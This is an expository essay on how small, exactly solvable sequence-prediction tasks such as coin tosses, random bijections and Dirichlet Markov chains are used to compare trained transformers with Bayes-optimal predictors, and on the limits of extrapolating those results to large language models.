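# What Small, Exactly Solvable Sequence Problems Can Show About Large Language Models

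## Small sequence problems and the best possible predictor

An exactly solvable sequence problem is an artificial prediction task in which the experimenter fully specifies the random process that produces the data. For example, a program picks a hidden bias for a coin and simulates a few hundred tosses, and a neural network forecasts each toss from the earlier ones. Because the experimenter knows the process, they can calculate the best possible forecast at each step and compare the network's forecast with it. Since about 2019, researchers have used such problems to study how networks learn from their input, and more recently to argue about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The networks in these experiments are often thousands of times smaller than a language model and are not trained on text.

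### Language models in brief

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. One openly released model, OLMo 2 1B, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and a token of web text averages a little under five characters (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). Given any sequence of tokens, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

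Most such models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For every position in the sequence, a head computes how relevant each earlier position is, averages information from those positions weighted by relevance, and adds the result to the vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes its forecast from the vector at the final position. The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what these parts compute. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a network with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters, which is typical of the small experiments. Qwen2.5-72B, an openly released language model, has 72 billion parameters.

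Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Post-training then prepares the model for use, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes post-training as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The small networks go through only something like pretraining, with artificial sequences in place of text, so the natural first comparison is with a language model that has not yet had post-training.

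Researchers were drawn to the comparison by in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input while the parameters stay fixed. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a model given "maison" paired with "house" and "chat" paired with "cat" completes "chien" with "dog". Similarly, the network that forecasts a coin has fixed parameters while the coin's bias changes from one sequence to the next, so it must estimate the bias from the tosses in the current sequence.

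### Log loss, and the unknown floor of natural text

Both kinds of network are trained to minimize log loss. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that appeared. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. The entropy of a random process is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows its true probabilities, which is the lowest expected loss possible. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.722 bits per toss.

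For a forecaster who does not have the true probabilities, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy} + \text{expected divergence of the forecast from the truth}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. On natural text, we can measure the left side of the equation but neither term on the right. If a model's loss is 0.6 bits per character, nobody can say how much of that comes from the unpredictability of English and how much from the model's errors.

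People have long tried to find the floor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text, and took the results to show that the entropy per character levels off once the guesser has seen about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the experiment with four language models on English web text, and the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, though it did seem to level off for poetry. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which hints that their loss may be close to the entropy. But a model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, and similar models may well miss the same patterns. The data do not even rule out an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero as the context grows.

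Anyone who needs a value for the floor therefore has to assume one. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) fitted their curves with floors from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte, or about 0.38 to 0.48 bits. A model with a loss of 0.60 bits per byte would have 0.22 bits of room for improvement with the lowest floor and 0.12 with the highest. Checking whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated does not help much either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a forecaster who ignores the context and always predicts the overall token frequencies is perfectly calibrated (tokens given a 5% probability occur 5% of the time) but terrible at predicting text.

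An artificial source has no such problem, because the experimenter wrote the probabilities down.

### Two coins

Suppose a program generates each sequence by picking one of two coins with equal probability and tossing that coin for the whole sequence. One coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Each coin is a source, the random process that generates a single sequence. The two coins form the source family, and the probabilities with which the program picks them are the prior. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses the family, the prior and the tosses so far, but is not given which coin the program picked.

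Before the first toss it can only average the two coins, which gives heads a probability of 0.5. Now the first toss comes up heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each coin by the probability which that coin gave to the data, then rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\Pr(\text{0.8 coin}\mid \text{H})=\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8.$$

These updated probabilities are the posterior, or the predictor's belief state. The forecast for the next toss, called the posterior predictive, is again an average of the coins' probabilities of heads, now weighted by the posterior: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a second head, the probability of the 0.8 coin rises to 0.64/0.68, or 0.941, and the forecast rises to 0.765. Further heads move the forecast towards 0.8 but never past it, because neither coin has a higher probability of heads.

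Even the Bayes-optimal predictor has a higher expected loss than a predictor that is given the coin's bias. Its expected loss is 1 bit on the first toss and 0.904 bits on the second, compared with 0.722 bits on every toss when the bias is given. The excess is called regret, and it arises because the Bayes-optimal predictor has to learn the bias from the sequence. The total regret over a sequence of any length is at most one bit, because the Bayes-optimal predictor always gives a sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it. A trained network may have a higher expected loss than the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the difference is its gap to Bayes.

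### Why the posterior predictive is optimal

Let $x$ stand for the tokens so far, $y$ for the next one, $\theta$ for the source and $\pi$ for the prior. The posterior predictive is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_\theta P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\pi(\theta\mid x),\qquad \pi(\theta\mid x)\propto \pi(\theta)\,P_\theta(x),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the sources form a continuum. The theorem is that no predictor $q$ that sees the same tokens has a lower expected log loss than $p$, when sources come from the prior.

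To prove it, fix $x$ and consider all the sequences that begin with it. Some come from one source and some from another, in the proportions $\pi(\theta\mid x)$, so across these sequences the next token has exactly the distribution $p(\cdot\mid x)$. The expected loss of $q$ at this point is $-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log q(y\mid x)$. Subtracting the expected loss of $p$ itself leaves

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)},$$

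which is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$. It cannot be negative. Since $\ln z\le z-1$, the same sum with the fraction turned upside down is at most $\sum_y \big(q(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x)\big)$ in natural logarithms, taken over the tokens that $p$ allows, and this is at most zero. Equality requires $q=p$. Averaging over all $x$ finishes the proof.

So when the network is tested on fresh draws from the training prior, its gap to Bayes is itself a KL divergence. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, state that for whole sequences the expected excess loss is the divergence between the network's distribution and the Bayesian one, which is zero only if the two are the same. The gap is worth measuring because a value near zero means that the network's forecasts nearly match the optimal ones on typical sequences, not merely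 that they score about as well.

### The same tosses under another prior

Suppose the program instead draws the bias uniformly from all values between 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged. The optimal forecast of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is then $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule. After one toss that lands heads, the forecast is 2/3, compared with 0.68 under the two-coin prior. After two tosses that both land heads, it is 3/4, compared with 0.765.

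Those differences are negligible for a single toss, but the two rules depend on the data in different ways. Under the two-coin prior, only the surplus of heads over tails matters, because each extra head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four. After 60 heads and 57 tails, the surplus is three, so the odds are 64 to 1 and the optimal forecast is 0.79. Under the uniform prior, the optimal forecast after the same tosses is 0.51. Both forecasts are correct, because a forecast is optimal only relative to a family and a prior. A researcher who compares a network with the optimum for the wrong prior will mistake correct forecasts for errors.

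In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) calculated how much knowing the right prior reduces loss in these two cases. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the Bayesian predictor's total loss over 256 predictions is 2.290 bits lower with the two-coin prior than with the uniform prior. They also trained a two-layer transformer on each prior, and the two networks' losses differed by 2.293 bits.

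### What training aims at and what a network reaches

The agreement between trained transformers and the Bayesian predictor is an experimental finding that the theorem does not guarantee, though the literature does not always distinguish the two. The proof lets $q$ be any function from token sequences to forecasts. A real transformer can compute only some of these functions, and because it is trained on a finite number of sequences by an imperfect algorithm, it may end up with a worse function than the best it could represent. Training a transformer to minimize log loss therefore does not by itself make it Bayesian. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a trained network to behave optimally. Realizability means that some setting of the parameters reproduces the Bayesian forecasts, and convergence means that training finds that setting.

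The theorem is also limited because it concerns expected loss, which weights each sequence by how often it occurs under the prior. With the two coins, 117 tosses containing exactly 60 heads turn up about once in a trillion sequences. A network could forecast nonsense there and barely raise its expected loss, so training would do almost nothing to correct it. The optimal forecast is still well defined, at 0.79, but a small gap to Bayes is no evidence that the network would produce it.

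Formally, the theorem also covers pretraining on natural text. Genewein and colleagues describe frontier models, the most capable models of the day, as implicitly trained on samples from an unknown and very rich distribution of data generators. If so, a Bayes-optimal predictor exists for them too. But nobody can write down the family of generators or the prior over them, so nobody can compute that predictor's forecasts, and researchers can judge only from indirect evidence whether a given model comes close to them.

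### Where the approach came from

Researchers were interpreting trained networks as Bayesian predictors before chatbots attracted wide interest. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) described training across many tasks as a way to build such predictors, and *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on small prediction and gambling tasks. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language models. On this account, a model that reads a few examples infers a hidden concept they share. The paper proved that this works for an artificial family of sources, assuming the model has fitted its pretraining data perfectly. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a practical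 method in which a transformer is trained on data sets sampled from any chosen prior and learns to approximate the posterior predictive in a single pass. Garg and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on linear functions of 20 variables, with a new function for each sequence, and got errors comparable to those of least squares, the optimal method for that problem. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied Markov chains, where the next token depends only on the current one. Its two-layer transformers first learned to count single tokens, then switched abruptly to counting which token follows which, and ended close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, December 2025) began a series of papers on what it named "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks with a computable posterior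 and far too many possible sources for a network to memorize. Transformers of about 2.7 million parameters came very close to the exact answer on these tasks.

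## Stating the claim and what must hold for it to carry over

On the Bayesian wind tunnels, networks with fewer than three million parameters came very close to the exact posterior. A natural summary of that result, "transformers do Bayesian inference in context", could refer to one transformer or all of them, to what they can do or what they normally do, and to networks trained on artificial sequences or on the internet. Each reading requires different evidence, so it helps experimenters to write down the claim they mean before they build anything.

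Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, offers a useful starting point. A model instance is a network with a particular architecture, particular initial parameters and a particular training dataset. Experiments only ever study instances, so anyone who generalizes from them has to name the population for which the instances stand. (For language models, Trott adds, nobody has clear principles for what a representative sample would be.) A claim about a sequence problem also needs a source family, a prior, a measure and a tolerance. Compare these two:

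- At least one transformer with under 3 million parameters, trained on coins whose biases are uniformly distributed, has a gap to Bayes below 0.01 bits per toss over 256 tosses.
- Every openly released language model with over 7 billion parameters, when it reads up to 256 coin tosses as text, forecasts the next toss to within 0.01 bits of Laplace's rule.

Someone could summarize either as "transformers infer a coin's bias", yet the first could easily be true and the second false.

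### Five kinds of claim

Let X be an ability, such as predicting the flips of a coin of unknown bias almost optimally. The table shows what one small experiment can establish about five kinds of claim about X. Claims with "every" and "no" have separate rows because an experiment bears on them in opposite ways.

| Claim | If a small transformer succeeds at X | If a small transformer fails at X |
|---|---|---|
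| Some transformer can do X | The claim is true | The question stays open |
| Ordinary training finds X | True for that training recipe, at roughly the observed success rate | That recipe failed in those runs, and another may work |
| Every transformer does X | One more case in its favor | The claim is false |
| No transformer does X | The claim is false | One more case in its favor |
| Transformers do X by mechanism M | There is now something to explain, but M needs its own test | No evidence about M |
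| Present large models do X | One reason for doubt is gone | At most a weak reason for doubt |

A success counts most against claims of impossibility, even if the experiment looks nothing like a language model. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) draws on the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who studied economic models that neither resemble the world nor represent its causes accurately. Such a model can still justify a change of mind about what is possible or necessary. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, households with only a mild preference for neighbors like themselves end up in sharply divided districts. The model did not explain segregation in any actual city, but it showed that sharp segregation does not require strong prejudice. Similarly, a small transformer that matches the Bayes-optimal predictor refutes the view that a network trained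 only to predict the next token can never weigh evidence correctly, though it does not show whether any chatbot does so.

A failed training run proves less, because other parameters of the same network might succeed. Showing that no network of some kind can do X requires a proof. For example, a recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. In one task, it reads $N$ keys, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and must then return the value for whichever key the experimenter chooses. There are $2^N$ ways to assign the values, but a state of $b$ bits can take only $2^b$ forms. If $b<N$, two different assignments must leave the network in the same state. The network then gives the same answer for both assignments, so it is wrong for one of them when tested on a key where they differ. This holds for every setting of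 the parameters and every training method. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) collects several results of this kind, including a proof that exact recall requires a state that grows at least in proportion to $N$. Another result concerns chains of $k$ look-ups, each of which depends on the last. A transformer needs at most $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, so six layers are enough for a chain of 16, whereas a recurrent model needs 16 layers or a much greater width.

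Claims about ordinary training are partly claims about success rates, since the same recipe can succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), one recipe for training a recurrent network produced a perfect solution to a recall task in one run out of ten. If the true rate is 10%, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Showing that training does not find a given solution therefore takes surprisingly many runs, even for small networks.

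A single counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. In an earlier version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, which have feed-forward layers but no attention. The perceptrons failed badly, and the paper concluded that attention was necessary for this kind of inference. The current version adds Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. On one of the wind tunnels, Mamba's error is about half the transformer's (0.024 bits against 0.049), so attention is not necessary there. Ujváry and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, gave small transformers unfamiliar prompts and found that they were less prone than the Bayesian predictor to settle on a single source. This refutes the claim that transformers always predict as a Bayesian would, but it doesn't show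 how often a large model departs from Bayesian prediction in this way.

Different mechanisms can produce the same forecasts, so a claim about mechanism needs more evidence than good forecasts. It also needs a definition of "the same mechanism". Trott lists five ways parts of two networks might correspond: they perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of weights. Trott then looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and nine training runs each. These heads generally emerged after about a thousand training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and appeared earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their depth varied much more than their timing. The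 evidence that these models share the mechanism is therefore strong for timing and weaker for depth. All 36 networks learned from the same text, so the study tests whether the mechanism carries over between model sizes and starting points, but not from artificial sequences to natural ones.

Readers are drawn to claims about present large models, but these are the claims a small experiment supports least. The disputes over whether in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, and over how much of it induction heads explain, both depend on whether findings from small models hold for large ones.

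### The lower-bound argument

Agarwal and colleagues end their paper by arguing that their wind tunnels establish a lower bound. If a model fails to do Bayesian inference on a task with a computable answer that it can't have memorized, they write, then "it cannot do so in natural language."

The paper's discussion section is more careful, saying only that a model that fails "offers little evidence of genuine inference capability in natural language". The paper also uses "lower bound" for a different claim, that transformers can implement Bayesian inference when the problem is well specified. The experiments establish this claim, and it is a lower bound because a success shows that the ability extends at least that far. The sentence in the conclusion would instead put an upper limit on what a failing model can do. Inferring that limit from a failed experiment requires three further premises.

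First, the task must isolate a skill that inference in natural language requires. Agarwal and colleagues' own results make this hard to maintain for "doing Bayes" as a whole. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, succeeds on a wind tunnel where it must work out a secret one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, but scores 0.5% on a recall task, which is chance. Agarwal and colleagues infer that Bayesian inference consists of at least three separable skills: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving stored items by content. So a failure on one wind tunnel points to at most one missing skill. The premise is fairly plausible for retrieval, because a reader of a novel has to look up earlier facts by name. But Agarwal and colleagues also note that recurrent networks and other alternatives often match transformers at predicting natural text. They reply,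 fairly, that average loss mixes inference with other kinds of modeling, but this leaves no independent measure of "doing Bayes in natural language" with which to check the premise. Ujváry and colleagues also found that their small transformers coped with some new combinations of familiar elements for which the Bayesian posterior is not defined, so sensible behavior may not always depend on Bayesian inference.

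The failing network must also have had a fair chance to learn. In the comparison with perceptrons, Agarwal and colleagues trained both architectures on a given task in the same way, but this may not have given each a fair chance. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports an extensive search over learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters. Recurrent networks learned recall and copying only within an extremely narrow range of rates, while transformers had no such instability. An experimenter who picks one learning rate for both architectures can easily miss that range, and the paper warns that earlier comparisons may have done so. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* also attributes much of recurrent networks' failure at retrieval to training. It describes companion work in which Boesch and Wee trained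 large recurrent models to imitate models with attention, and increased the difficulty only while retrieval accuracy held up. Success rose from one partial case in three runs to three out of three, and the method also worked in two of three runs with 8 billion parameters. In the current version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues write that their comparisons describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, "not absolute capability limits", which seems hard to reconcile with the "cannot" in their conclusion.

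The remaining premise is that if a small network fails, a large one of the same kind will fail too. This is the least plausible of the three, because people build larger models mainly to do things smaller ones cannot. Even the recall proof does not support it, since a network with a 64-bit state cannot store 100 arbitrary binary values but one with a 1,000-bit state might.

A defender could avoid the premise about size by testing the large model itself in the wind tunnel. That is a sensible experiment, but it raises the question of a fair chance in another form. The large model learned its prior from text, so that prior is not the experimenter's. A language model that forecasts 0.51 after 60 heads and 57 tails is far from the two-coin optimum, but it may have a prior closer to uniform.

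The strong version of the argument therefore fails unless a proof replaces the failed training run, but the milder version still holds. A wind tunnel is not evidence that a model can do inference if that model failed.

### Four kinds of validity

The premises about skill and size are instances of more general problems, for which social scientists have long had names. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply those names to experiments on large models. They start from a training recipe $\psi$, which covers everything controllable about training, a change to it $a$ (the treatment) and an outcome $y$. The effect of the change is

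$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)\mid\psi],$$

the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. For example, $a$ could be replacing attention with recurrent layers, and $y$ the accuracy of a language model's answers about long documents. Measuring this directly at the frontier would mean training several enormous models, so researchers measure something cheaper, and four things can go wrong. Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable given the number of runs. Internal validity is about whether the change really caused the difference. Then there is external validity, which holds if the effect is the same under the recipe that the claim is about, and construct validity, which holds if the treatment and outcome stand for what the researcher meant by them.

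König and colleagues distinguish between replacing the model and replacing the treatment or outcome. A proxy model follows the original recipe with much less compute. This makes statistical and internal validity easy to obtain, because the researcher can do many runs and control what differs between them. But it threatens external validity, which requires $\tau(a,y;\psi)=\tau(a,y;\psi')$, where $\psi'$ is the lower-compute recipe. Keeping the large model but substituting another treatment or outcome threatens construct validity. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on some documents for several passes to study what it would have memorized from one pass in pretraining. König and colleagues argue that this tends to overestimate leakage, since repetition increases memorization and models usually forget what they saw once, early on.

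Using an exactly solvable problem involves both kinds of substitution at once. A small transformer trained on coin tosses is not a proxy model in König and colleagues' sense, because its recipe differs in data as well as in number of parameters. The outcome also changes, from answers about documents to a gap to Bayes. If the treatment changes the training text, such as by adding more computer code, it also needs an artificial substitute. In the attention example, the researcher needs the effect on $y$ under $\psi$ to agree with the effect on some $y'$ under a $\psi'$ that has almost nothing in common with $\psi$. One effect is measured in bits and the other in percentage points of accuracy, so at best the sign carries over, or the ranking of several treatments.

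This is a much larger risk than with a scaled-down language model, and even those have a mixed record. König and colleagues cite one team that accurately predicted a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite studies in which such predictions failed once the training data mixture changed. In another study they cite, small runs were no longer a valid guide to which data to use once other training settings changed. In their view, proxy experiments alone can never settle whether a result holds across scale, so someone has to check it at a larger size. They point out that announcing a "scaling law" usually means claiming external validity.

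Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, gives an older example with artificial data. Greydanus built a tiny imitation of a standard image-recognition dataset, with 40 numbers per example, and used it to learn an activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer of a network. The learned function clearly beat the usual choices on the tiny dataset. On real images its final test loss was only middling, although it still lowered the training loss quickly early in training, which was what Greydanus had optimized it to do. Whether the result carried over therefore depended on which outcome was measured. Greydanus still defends small experiments, noting that dropout and Adam, two very widely used training techniques, began as experiments on small images. People later confirmed the value of both techniques on larger problems.

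### The differences that must not matter

Researchers who apply a result from a solvable problem to a frontier model have to show, or openly assume, that the particular claim still holds despite the following differences between the two settings.

- The networks differ in size. Qwen2.5-72B has about 27,000 times as many parameters as Agarwal and colleagues' transformers. With the extra capacity, a large model may find a solution that the small one could not, or store thousands of special cases where the small one had to compute.
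- The data differ in kind as well as in quantity. A wind tunnel draws every sequence from one source family with a known prior, and makes memorization useless on purpose. Web text comes from an unknown number of processes and often repeats itself, so memorization pays.
- The objectives can differ even though both kinds of training use log loss. One of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. At the start of each sequence they gave the network the probabilities that govern the process, and they trained it to report its beliefs about the hidden state. Nobody gives a language model the rules of the text it is reading, and in pretraining it learns only to predict the next token.
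- Frontier models go through post-training, which favors high-scoring outputs, and the posterior predictive need not be among them. The theorem about log loss does not cover this stage.
- Some behaviors may appear only above a certain size. As König and colleagues observe, by definition nobody can study these with networks below the threshold. The usual remedy is to track something that changes smoothly with size, such as pretraining loss, but that is a different outcome and brings back the problem of construct validity.

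A possibility claim about small transformers needs none of these assumptions, while a claim that present chatbots are approximately Bayesian needs all five.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face the same difficulty with laboratory animals. They study rats because they cannot run the experiment on people. To justify applying the results to people, they need to know that rats and people are alike in the respects that matter for the effect. But if they knew that much about people, they would have little need to study rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews with language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

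One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easier for people who know less, because they are aware of fewer differences. Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the steps of the process in the animal, identify the steps where the target is most likely to differ, and compare only those. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by molds, cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers found that rats, mice and humans begin to metabolize the poison in a similar way, but at the next stage mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without giving people the poison.

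The comparison also yielded a lower bound. The poison damages DNA by binding to it, and it bound less in rats than in human cells, which suggests that the effect in people is at least as strong as in rats. Trott cautions that the comparison was between living rats and human cells in a dish. Still, this bound rests on measurements in both the target and the model, whereas the argument from failed wind tunnels has no measurement in the target.

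Language models are in some ways easier targets for extrapolation than people. Anyone with the hardware can feed coin tosses to an openly released model and switch off its attention heads one at a time. Researchers cannot train dozens of frontier models or compute the optimum for natural text, so circular reasoning is a problem mainly for claims that need one of those. For other claims, they can check whether a large model uses the same process as a small one. If a small transformer forecasts coin tosses by counting heads and tails and combining the counts with a prior, a researcher can look for the counts in a large model without knowing everything else about it.

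The choice of step matters, however. Steel recommends late steps because any important earlier difference should show up there, but this is not always true of neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues found that Mamba's last layer sorts its inputs into five clusters, one for each hidden state, and that transformers form the same clusters through a quite different mechanism. Agreement at the last layer would therefore be poor evidence of agreement in earlier layers.

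### Is there a Reynolds number for sequence problems?

Real wind tunnels escape the circle by another route. Engineers can transfer measurements from a small model aircraft to a large one because they know which quantities have to match. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Similarity in Wind Tunnel Testing* (2002) explains, in many applications the lift and drag coefficients depend on only three numbers: the angle of the wing to the flow, the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) and the Reynolds number,

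$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{\rho V L}{\mu},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ its speed, $L$ the length of the aircraft and $\mu$ the viscosity of the air. The Reynolds number measures how strong the inertia of the flow is relative to its viscosity, and it has no units. If all three numbers match, the coefficients match too, whatever the size of the model.

Shrinking the aircraft lowers the Reynolds number, so something else has to compensate. According to the National Academies' *Aeronautical Speed Regimes and Test Parameters*, a quarter-scale test at the right Mach and Reynolds numbers requires higher pressure and lower temperature, by a combined factor of four. The historical page *Reynolds Number* credits Osborne Reynolds, who discovered the number in 1883, with finding that a small model gives invalid results when tested at the same air pressure the full-size aircraft meets. To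 get valid results, NACA, an American government agency for aeronautics, built a tunnel with variable air density. Matching is often impractical. In a tunnel that uses ordinary air and reaches only 200 miles per hour, reproducing a take-off at about that speed would require a full-size model. But engineers know which mismatches they can tolerate. Below about Mach 0.3, they ignore the Mach number because it has little effect.

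Agarwal and colleagues' wind tunnels have the controlled conditions of a real one, but no number that is matched between the small system and the large one. There are a few candidates for such a number. For recall in recurrent networks, one is the number of binary values to store divided by the number of bits in the state. When this ratio is above one, exact recall is impossible at any size, so a small network and a very large one fail for the same reason. Another candidate, for the linear-function learning task that Garg and colleagues used, is the number of examples divided by the number of unknown coefficients, $k/d$. If the coefficients have a standard normal prior, the inputs are random Gaussian and the $k<d$ examples are noiseless, the best possible predictor's expected squared error is $1-k/d$ times its error with no examples. Ten examples of a 20-variable function therefore leave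 half the error, as do 100 examples of a 200-variable one.

These ratios measure how hard the problem is, but not whether training will find the solution. That may also depend on other ratios, such as training tokens per parameter or distinct sources per parameter. An experimenter can test a candidate ratio by training networks of several sizes and plotting their gap to Bayes against it. If the curves for different sizes coincide, the ratio captures what matters over that range. Theory has helped with choosing learning rates, since Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out in 2021 how to scale a network so that the best learning rate for a narrow version is also close to the best for a wide one. But engineers can derive their full list of numbers from the equations of fluid motion, while nobody has equations that do this for training on text, so researchers can't know whether their list is complete.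 Nobody can count the sources in web text either, so the values of some ratios for frontier models are unknown.

Wind-tunnel testing also suggests caution about matching one condition at a time. According to the National Academies, combining a test at the right Reynolds number with another at the right Mach number is not nearly as effective as a single test that matches both. The analogous experiments here would be giving artificial sequences to a large model and training a small model on natural text. Both are worth doing, but neither would show an effect that requires both a large model and natural text.

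## Choosing a problem and computing its optimum

An optimal forecast rarely depends on every detail of the sequence. For a coin of unknown bias, it depends only on the numbers of heads and tails so far, so any two sequences with the same counts lead to the same forecast. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. As Feder and Urbanke point out, an optimal predictor then has two parts, a statistic $S$ of the sequence and a function $F$ that turns the statistic into a forecast:

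$$p(y\mid x)=F(S(x))_y.$$

The prior determines $F$, so the two-coin prior and the uniform prior give different forecasts from the same counts. The statistic largely determines what skill a problem tests, so it is a good thing to consider first when choosing a problem.

### Random bijections

A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, like a substitution cipher. In one of the wind tunnels of Agarwal and colleagues, a program draws a random bijection $f$ of 20 symbols for each sequence and lists 19 input–output pairs without repeating an input. The network predicts each output from the earlier pairs and the current input. Before the $k$-th pair, $k-1$ outputs are already taken and the rest are equally likely:

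$$P(f(x_k)=y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{21-k} & \text{if } y \text{ is unused,}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The uncertainty is therefore $\log_2(21-k)$ bits, which is 4.322 bits before the first pair and 4.248 before the second. The first revealed pair removes 0.074 bits, and each later pair removes more. Going from three candidates to two removes 0.585 bits, and only the last step, from two candidates to one, removes a whole bit. Agarwal and colleagues write that the curve "shrinks by one bit whenever a mapping is revealed", which contradicts their formula and would leave nothing to learn after five pairs. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the correct step. The error doesn't affect the original measurements, which use the formula.

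Because no input repeats, the forecast doesn't depend on which input went with which output. The only statistic the predictor needs is the set of used outputs, and the skill it needs is elimination. When an input does repeat, the predictor also has to look up the earlier answer, and the optimal forecast becomes certain. Agarwal and colleagues rule out repeats in their description of the task but report separate results for repeated inputs, so anyone who reuses the task should decide which version they want.

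### Markov chains with random rows

A Markov chain has a probability distribution over next symbols for each current symbol, and these distributions are the rows of its transition matrix. Edelman and colleagues drew each row independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. Its parameters are positive numbers $\alpha_j$, one per symbol, and setting them all to one makes every probability vector equally likely. If symbol $j$ has followed symbol $i$ a total of $c_{ij}$ times, the optimal forecast after $i$ is

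$$P(j\mid i,x)=\frac{c_{ij}+\alpha_j}{\sum_m (c_{im}+\alpha_m)}.$$

The parameters act like extra observations made before the sequence starts. For example, take three symbols with every $\alpha_j=1$, and suppose that A has been followed by B four times and by C once. After the next A, the forecast for B is $(4+1)/(5+3)=0.625$. The forecast for another A is 0.125, even though A has never followed A. To match these forecasts, a network must find the earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count which symbols followed them.

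The formula is exact only if the first symbol carries no information about the matrix. Edelman and colleagues drew the first symbol from the chain's long-run frequencies, and they note that this makes the formula slightly wrong, by an amount that becomes negligible in long sequences. The error is noticeable in very short ones. For a chain with two possible symbols, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that the second symbol will differ from the first. The exact value is $\tfrac43(1-\ln 2)=0.409$, because a chain is more likely to start on a symbol that it seldom leaves. A network that found the exact answer would beat the formula by 0.024 bits on that prediction. If a network reliably beats a formula on fresh draws from its training prior, the formula is not the optimum.

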